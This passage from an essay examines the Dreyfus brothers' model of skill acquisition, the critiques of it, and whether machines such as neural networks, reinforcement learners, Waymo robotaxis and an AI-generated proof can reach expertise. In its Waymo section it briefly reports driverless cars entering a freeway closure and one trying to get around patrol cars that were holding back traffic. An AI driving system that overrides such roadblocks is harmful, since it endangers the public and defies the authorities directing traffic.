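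Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, called this a caricature. They accused Gobet of ignoring a condition in *Mind over Machine*, which states that experts don't solve problems or make decisions "when things are proceeding normally". The book also has a section on how experts deliberate. Stuart had discussed de Groot in a 1982 paper, quoting his remark that a grandmaster knows immediately in which direction to search.

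In that paper Stuart gave two reasons for not drawing general conclusions from search in chess. First, a chess position is complete and objective, so a player can judge an imagined future position as intuitively as the one on the board, which decision-makers in other fields usually can't do. Second, strong masters still play at expert level with ten seconds a move, so their calculations can't be crucial.

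The first reason is fair, but it also weakens the brothers' own argument. If chess is so unusual, Julio Kaplan's fast games while adding numbers are weaker evidence about nurses and managers. The second reason shows that a player can play well by intuition, but not that search adds nothing. Testing whether it does would require comparing the moves that the same players choose quickly and slowly.

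In *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, Gobet (2018) considered normal and abnormal situations separately. He accepted that two of de Groot's three positions might be unusual, but argued that the third was surely normal, since several players remarked that it resembled positions or openings they knew, and they searched anyway. For abnormal situations, he found conflicting statements in *Mind over Machine* that experts reflect on their intuitions without calculating and that chess players do calculate ahead. He could find no explanation of when each applied. He also quoted Stuart's 2004 summary, in which an expert normally "does not even think".

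Dreyfus and Rousse are right that the condition was in the book from the start, and Gobet's short summary left it out. But his evidence about the familiar position meets the condition, and they did not address that evidence in their 2018 reply.

The two sides also have different skills in mind. Rousse and Dreyfus see a basic continuity between everyday skills, such as walking down a crowded street, and elite ones, such as playing professional baseball. They cite the philosopher Barbara Montero and the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson as opponents of this view. This disagreement matters because most people stopped trying to get better at walking long ago, so it is no surprise that they do it without thinking. A concert violinist may still be trying to improve, and would then have more reason to think about what she is doing.

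### Are there stages at all?

Gobet and his colleague Philippe Chassy also objected that no evidence shows expertise developing in discrete stages. Zhang and Wang think that rules fade too suddenly after competence. They find the step from proficiency to expertise even more abrupt, because the rules disappear altogether.

Rousse and Dreyfus now describe the stages more loosely. Someone teaching herself Photoshop may move between the first two stages, reading a few pages of the manual, playing with the program until she gets stuck, and going back to the manual. Some talented musicians skip the novice stage and learn the rules later. Experts can drop to any lower stage when something unfamiliar happens. But Rousse and Dreyfus still insist that a novice can't jump straight to competence.

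This is plausible, but it makes a stage a way of handling a particular task at a particular moment, rather than a level that a person has reached. An employer should therefore be wary of labeling a nurse "proficient". Researchers could still test the claim about order by following learners for several years to see whether they come to recognize situations intuitively before they respond intuitively. They could also check whether the changes come in jumps.

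### Two kinds of deliberation

Rousse and Dreyfus answer Gobet's charge of contradiction more fully in the 2021 chapter. They distinguish calculative deliberation, in which a performer has no perspective to guide her and falls back on rules and separate facts, from perspectival deliberation, in which she already has an intuitive perspective and tests it or tries to improve it.

When a situation is too new for them, experts calculate. A musician who has played only small clubs may have to perform on a big stage with monitors and a light show. He has to learn a maxim, such as turning down the amplifier or stepping away from it when he hears high-pitched feedback. An American driver in England has to keep reminding herself which way the traffic flows. Rousse and Dreyfus regard this as a temporary drop in performance.

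Perspectival deliberation takes two main forms. If more than one perspective occurs to an expert, she can imagine where each would lead and compare the results, taking account of risk and urgency. Or she may have a single perspective but feel uneasy because a detail that now seems unimportant has mattered before. She can then concentrate on that detail and see whether the situation starts to look different. A chess player who does this may suddenly see the board as her opponent does and avoid a blunder.

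Experts can also change perspective without deliberating, which Rousse and Dreyfus call "reflexive reorientation". A baseball outfielder running to catch a ball attends to its angle and perhaps to the sun. If the ball carries further than he expected, he stops trying to catch it, and the wall, the runners and the batter's speed become important instead.

The brothers had already called the second kind "deliberative rationality" in 1986, so they did not invent the distinction to answer Gobet. Hubert later gave a talk on intuitive, deliberative and calculative models of expert performance, which he began by crediting the psychologist Gary Klein with getting him interested in expertise. When Jack Thorpe of the Air Force asked for advice on training pilots for emergencies, Klein had told him to read Hubert's book *What Computers Can't Do*.

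Much of the search in de Groot's records could count as the first form of perspectival deliberation, since the players were looking ahead along lines of play they had found by intuition. This brings the model close to Gobet's view that experts use intuition and search together, though the Dreyfuses and Gobet would still disagree about how much the search contributes.

However, the boundary between the two kinds of deliberation is unclear. Rousse and Dreyfus's cases of calculative deliberation include an expert who has more than one intuitive perspective. A few pages later, their first example of perspectival deliberation is choosing between two or more intuitive perspectives. They put the same situation in both categories, so Gobet could repeat his complaint.

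### The fire at Mann Gulch

Rousse and Dreyfus's most dramatic example is the Mann Gulch forest fire in Montana in August 1949. A team of smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote areas, went to fight what looked like a small fire. Suddenly it was 200 yards away and coming towards them, with flames 30 feet high. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, ordered the men to turn and head for the top of the ridge, where there was less to burn.

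The route took them through grass two and a half feet tall, and the fire kept gaining. Dodge told the men to drop their tools. He then lit a fire in the grass in front of them and told everyone to lie down in the burned patch. The others thought he had gone mad, and none followed him. Dodge survived in the ashes. Two other men lived, and thirteen died.

On Rousse and Dreyfus's reading, Dodge at first saw the grass as something to get through quickly, though he may have felt vaguely uneasy about it. As he lost confidence in reaching the ridge, he concentrated on the grass, and his long experience of fires let him see it as something he could burn first, leaving the main fire no fuel there.

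This account may be right, but the Dreyfuses offer it only as plausible. They take it from an article by the organization theorist Karl Weick, who relied on Norman Maclean's book about the fire, so their reconstruction of Dodge's thinking is third-hand. Someone else could use the same facts to argue that Dodge reasoned that fire needs fuel, grass is fuel, and burned grass can't burn again. Both accounts are consistent with his lighting the match. The example helps explain perspectival deliberation, but it is not evidence that Dodge engaged in it.

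### Can anything count against the model?

The same difficulty affects the model more generally, because almost anything an expert does will fit one of its descriptions. If she acts at once, the situation counts as normal. If she works through the problem step by step, the situation counts as new to her. If she reflects on a hunch, she counts as deliberating perspectivally, which Rousse and Dreyfus allow even in familiar situations if the stakes are high and there is time.

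The qualification therefore answers the charge that the brothers thought experts never deliberate, but it also makes the model harder to test. Researchers could make testing easier by deciding in advance what counts as normal. They could ask chess players which positions look familiar, show them the same positions weeks later and record the first move that occurs to each player. The players could then take as long as they liked, and the researchers could use a chess program to check whether their final choices were better. The brothers wrote in *Mind over Machine* that the quality of a move depends "surprisingly little" on anything beyond intuition, so if the players often improved their moves in familiar positions, that would count against the model, whatever their thinking was called.

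### What experts can't see from the inside

Experts' accounts of their work do not settle the matter either. In *What is Skilled Coping?*, Simon Høffding uses interviews with a professional string quartet to criticize Hubert's sharp division between absorbed action and reflection. He concludes that skilled performance covers a range of connected mental states, some of them highly reflective. The brothers had also relied on performers' accounts but reached a different conclusion.

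The philosopher John Searle thought Hubert's descriptions left too much out. In an exchange that Zhang and Wang recount, he argued that a tennis player has to know the score and, above all, wants to win. Hubert replied that not all sport involves so much pressure, and that a tense player should relax and simply respond to the situation, as a Zen master would. This may be good advice, but it doesn't show what tennis players actually have in mind.

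Selinger and Crease accept that first-person description reveals things about expertise that an outside observer misses. They credit Hubert with showing that an expert's authority rests on more than ideology and connections. But they object that he assumed training removes the prejudices and hidden agendas a person started with.

The skill model suggests why an expert might not notice a prejudice, since a prejudice can direct attention in the same way as a perspective. A doctor who has learned to take one group's complaints of pain less seriously won't feel that she is ignoring evidence, because the complaints will seem unimportant to her. Perspectival deliberation could help if something made her uneasy. But that unease is supposed to come from past experience of missing something important, and she may never have found out what she missed.

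Rousse and Dreyfus give an everyday example that supports Selinger and Crease. Some men learn to sit on trains with their legs wide apart and their arms across the neighbouring seats. They do this without thinking, as experts do, but some now think about how they sit because other people have shamed them for "manspreading".

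## Can machines reach expertise? From expert systems to 2026

The statement that machines cannot be experts can mean at least three things:

- A program that applies rules stated by experts cannot match those experts.
- No machine of any kind can perform above the level of competence.
- No machine can care how its work turns out, or answer for it, as an expert does.

The Dreyfus brothers held that stated rules are not enough for expertise. When they called expert systems "at best competent" in about 1997, they meant only programs that follow such rules. They also expected researchers to give up on rule-based machine intelligence by the end of the century.

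The Dreyfus brothers came closest to ruling out all machines when Hubert wrote in *On the Internet* that "only emotional, involved, embodied human beings can become proficient and expert" (quoted in *From Novice to Expert*, a post on the blog The Frailest Thing). He was warning enthusiasts for distance learning, so he had students in mind, but taken literally the remark excludes every machine. Elsewhere both brothers left room for machines that learn.

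In *Intelligence without representation*, Hubert Dreyfus (2002) observed that artificial networks have "no emotional response" to their failures and successes. He was describing the networks of the time, and did not argue that no machine could ever have such a response. The idea that experts must answer for their work entered the discussion of AI mainly through Stuart Dreyfus's co-author B. Scot Rousse in 2026.

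Even the claim about stated rules needs a qualification. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Grandmasters had helped its programmers with the rules for judging positions, and the computer combined these rules with a search through enormous numbers of possible moves. Its win shows that a program can outplay grandmasters without most of their knowledge, at least in a game where it can look far ahead, though it doesn't show that grandmasters think by such rules.

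### What the brothers allowed for machines that learn

An artificial neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, needs no rules from an expert. Usually, a modeller supplies examples of situations paired with the right responses, and a learning procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network produces those responses. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) wrote that their skill model had "cried out for connectionist implementation", meaning implementation in networks of this kind.

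Neural networks had already changed the brothers' theory. In 1986 they had suggested that an expert stores a large number of past situations and finds the one most like the present. By the 1988 paperback of *Mind over Machine* they had dropped the stored memories and held instead that experience changes the connections in the brain, so that a new situation produces a response directly. Stuart Dreyfus (2014), in *System 0*, adds that the publisher reprinted the 1986 text by mistake in 2000 and corrected this only after the brothers complained in 2010, so new copies sold during that decade contained the older theory.

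The brothers worried about how a network would treat new cases. They retold a story, which they called a legend, about an army project to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network did well on its training photographs and on others from the same batches, but failed completely on new pictures of the same woods. Eventually someone noticed that the photographs with tanks came from a sunny day and the rest from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognize shadows.

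The Dreyfuses added that two networks can agree on tens of thousands of training cases yet respond quite differently to a new one, because the cases do not determine all the adjustable connections. Human experts also learn from different cases, but they mostly agree. The brothers thought this was because experts start with the same schooling, which leaves an imprint on the brain even after experience has replaced the rules. A network should therefore acquire concepts as rich as a student's before it learns from large numbers of cases, but nobody knew how to build such a network.

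The Dreyfuses concluded that there was no ground for optimism about general artificial intelligence in the next century. But they saw "no obvious theoretical reason" why networks could not succeed in isolated domains such as chess, where human needs and social behaviour hardly matter. So they did not rule out machines exceeding competence in such domains.

In games, machines turned out not to need the schooling. Within two years, Gerald Tesauro published a backgammon program that learned entirely by playing against itself. Stuart later acknowledged that it played as well as the best people in the world. DeepMind's AlphaZero has since become superhuman at chess in the same way, starting with only the rules.

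Hubert was more pessimistic about machines handling everyday life. He argued in 2002 that people notice the same similarities because their brains have the same structure, their bodies lead them to meet things in a similar order, and they find similar outcomes satisfying. A network without a body would share none of this with us, and he expected it to look "hopelessly stupid".

That forecast was wrong. Language models have no bodies, yet people use them to write software, draft legal documents and help diagnose disease. This may be possible because the models learn from text written by people who have bodies and have already sorted the world into the kinds of things that matter to them.

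### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher who can supply the right response for every example, only a measure of how well things went. But after losing a long game, the learner has to work out which moves were at fault, a difficulty Stuart calls blame assignment.

A method that Richard Sutton published in 1988 addresses this by training two parts of a program together. The "actor" selects an action in each situation, and the "critic" predicts how much reward is still to come. Stuart Dreyfus (2010), in *Neuroscience and operations research*, explains how they learn, which comes down to a loop:

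1. The critic estimates the future reward from the present situation. Call this V(old).
2. The actor selects an action, with some variation so that it occasionally tries something new.
3. The situation changes, and the program receives a reward, which is often zero.
4. The critic estimates the future reward from the new situation, V(new).
5. The program calculates an error: reward + V(new) − V(old).
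6. If the error is positive, the program raises V(old) slightly and makes that action more likely in that situation. If the error is negative, it does the reverse.

One of Stuart's examples is a baseball outfielder running for a fly ball. The reward is 1 if he is close enough when it comes down and 0 if he isn't. Suppose the critic estimates his chance of success at 0.4, then at 0.6 after he moves left. The error is 0 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so moving left becomes more likely next time, although the ball is still in the air. Over many attempts, the credit for a catch spreads back to the early steps.

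The outfielder never calculates where the ball will land. Stuart calls this kind of learning "model-free", as in the title of his 2004 paper, *Totally Model-Free Learned Skillful Coping*. By 2010 he thought it explained what he and Hubert had meant by intuition, including why experts cannot state their rules.

He also thought that the brain learns in roughly this way, with the chemical dopamine as the reward signal. His evidence includes people with amnesia who learned to read mirror-reversed text but could not remember practising, and people with Parkinson's disease who lost practised skills while their memory for facts stayed intact. These cases show that skill and factual memory can each be impaired without the other, but they don't show that a chess master at the board uses only skill. In the closest study he cites, researchers scanned people who had spent 15 weeks learning a simplified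 form of Japanese chess, which is a long way from mastery.

### Can a reward do the work of joy and regret?

Positive and negative errors make a program more or less likely to repeat an action, much as joy and regret are supposed to strengthen or weaken a learner's perspectives. Tesauro's backgammon program reached the top level of play this way, although there is no reason to think it felt either emotion.

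Stuart wrote in 2014 that emotion is essential for acquiring a skill, because it provides the reward signal, but plays no role in performing one. If emotion matters only as the source of that signal, a machine that gets its signal from a score can do without emotion.

A program may even cope better with luck than a human driver. If it overtook recklessly once and got away with it, it would learn the wrong lesson, as a person would. But it can repeat the manoeuvre thousands of times in simulation, and the crashes will lower the critic's estimate.

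Still, Sutton's basic method leaves out part of the learning the brothers attributed to emotion. As Stuart pointed out, it learns actions under a fixed perspective. He knew of nobody who had explained in detail how perspective and action work together in the brain, though by 2010 researchers were starting to build programs that learn when to change goals.

Hubert also noted that in reinforcement learning the researcher defines success, while for an agent in the world it depends on the agent's own satisfaction. A nurse who has kept perfect charts but still feels bad about a patient's night may realize that she was paying attention to the wrong thing. Nothing would prompt a program rewarded for perfect charts to change. People's rewards can mislead them too. Stuart mentions addiction, in which something hijacks the brain's reward system.

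### Waymo on the road and at a roadblock

The brothers themselves used driving as an example, and they counted ordinary experienced drivers as experts. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports that Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. It would be strange to call a driver that much safer than the experts merely competent.

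By contrast, Fortune also reported that several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure, and that one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. On 11 November California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later it was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

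Most people would see at once that a line of patrol cars changes what a driver should be trying to do. In the model's terms, they would no longer see the cars as an obstacle to get past, but the road as one they must not use. Stuart wrote in 2014 that skill built from experience is poorly suited to sudden changes that make the usual response inappropriate, and that people then have to think. The closure fits this description, although the cause could also have been as ordinary as an out-of-date map.

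The safety record still matters despite the closure. Human experts make mistakes too, and the Dreyfuses never required an expert to handle everything. But injury crashes measure only part of driving, and a self-driving car can be much safer than people on most days and still do something at a roadblock that few human drivers would do.

### Mastery and the exponent 9/4

Mathematics offers a test of mastery, the stage at which performers look for new ways of acting and may change their field. Computers constantly multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. For two tables with n rows and n columns, the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, so doubling n takes eight times as many. Over several decades, researchers lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

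They were wrong. Andreas Maier (November 2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof on 24 November that the exponent is exactly 9/4. For very large tables, doubling n therefore means about 4.8 times the work. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved it again. The November paper added the proof that no faster method exists, with the exponent formalized in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

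The proof changed its field at least as much as Dick Fosbury changed the high jump. If mastery is judged by results, a machine has achieved it, but the proof is not evidence that the machine got there by the route the skill model describes. It also matters that people had decided long before that this exponent was worth finding.

The claim that no machine can perform above competence is therefore false. Hubert's remark about "emotional, involved, embodied human beings" is also false if it was about the quality of work and not just how people learn. The brothers' argument that experts cannot put their skill into rules still stands, and the success of systems that learn from experience somewhat supports it. Neither case shows whether a machine can care about what it does. When Waymo's cars went wrong, California acted against the company, and the company stopped the rides.

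### Directing work and answering for it

Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, ask what this leaves for human experts. Massimo Scapini works at the company Anchorsite AI. He and Rousse think expertise is turning into "orchestration", in which experts direct AI systems, judge work they may be unable to do themselves, and take responsibility for it.

Their main example is an accountant at a restaurant chain whom one of them worked with and whom they call Maya. She had 15 years' experience and thought of AI as cheating. Then her managers gave her three months to build a live revenue report in Power BI, a data program she had never used. She reckoned she would have needed two years of courses to become even a beginner.

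At first she pasted in code from ChatGPT and nothing worked. She did better when she stopped telling it to do the job and asked which steps she needed to take. She compared every result with her Excel reports and the company's accounts, so she noticed when the program returned a whole fiscal year instead of the days she had asked for. When ChatGPT kept repeating answers that didn't help, she turned to a WhatsApp group, where a financial controller in Mexico City showed her how he had organized his data.

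Rousse and Scapini describe three stages, which start from existing experience in a field:

- **Awakening:** She realizes that her old intuitions no longer fit the job, as an expert does in an unfamiliar situation.
- **Calibration:** She practises where mistakes are cheap, checks the output and learns when to rely on it. This corresponds to the path from competence to expertise.
- **Reimagination:** She asks whether the job should keep its present form, much as a master would.

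Maya mostly illustrates the first two. Their example of reimagination is IKEA, which gave routine customer enquiries to an AI assistant and retrained about 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior-design advisers.

Maya's success depended on already having the right figures. She could catch a wrong total without understanding the code, but her accounting experience would not have helped her find a security flaw in it. Her checks were also closer to a competent performer's reasoning than to intuition. In some fields a machine can do the checking, as Lean did for the matrix exponent. The human expert then has to confirm that the machine checked the statement people cared about.

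Rousse and Scapini have a better case on responsibility. They treat delivering software as a promise that it will do what the client needs, that somebody will repair it if it doesn't, and that somebody will make amends if the project fails. They leave open whether machines will ever handle such relationships convincingly. Even if they do, Rousse and Scapini argue, people should not hand over responsibility completely, because that would create the bureaucracy Hannah Arendt described, in which "there is nobody left with whom one can argue". This extends the brothers' 2005 warning about bureaucracy, but it concerns how people should organize their institutions and doesn't identify anything a machine is unable to do.

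### Who will learn the job?

Maya could check ChatGPT's output because she had done restaurant accounts for 15 years. Rousse and Scapini worry that her successors won't be able to develop that kind of judgment, because AI may take over the junior work in which people develop it. They cite 2025 studies that found falling junior employment in jobs exposed to AI, but note that economists still dispute the cause.

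Newer evidence is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. But Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reports that Canadian employers were also hiring fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

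The American gap is large enough to take seriously, but a smaller intake could still produce enough senior accountants. There may be a more serious problem for the skill model that doesn't show up in job figures. A firm can hire as many trainees as before and have them pass along answers from an AI system. If an answer is wrong, the trainee can blame the system, as a novice blames the rules she was given, because she made no choice of her own to regret.

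Rousse and Scapini propose "AI-calibrated apprenticeship", in which trainees would do some of the work by hand, compare AI output with known cases, study its failures and discuss them with a human mentor. A new accountant, for example, would do enough reconciliations herself to sense when one looked wrong. They have not tested this. A firm could test it by having half its trainees commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, then comparing how many planted errors each group caught a year later.
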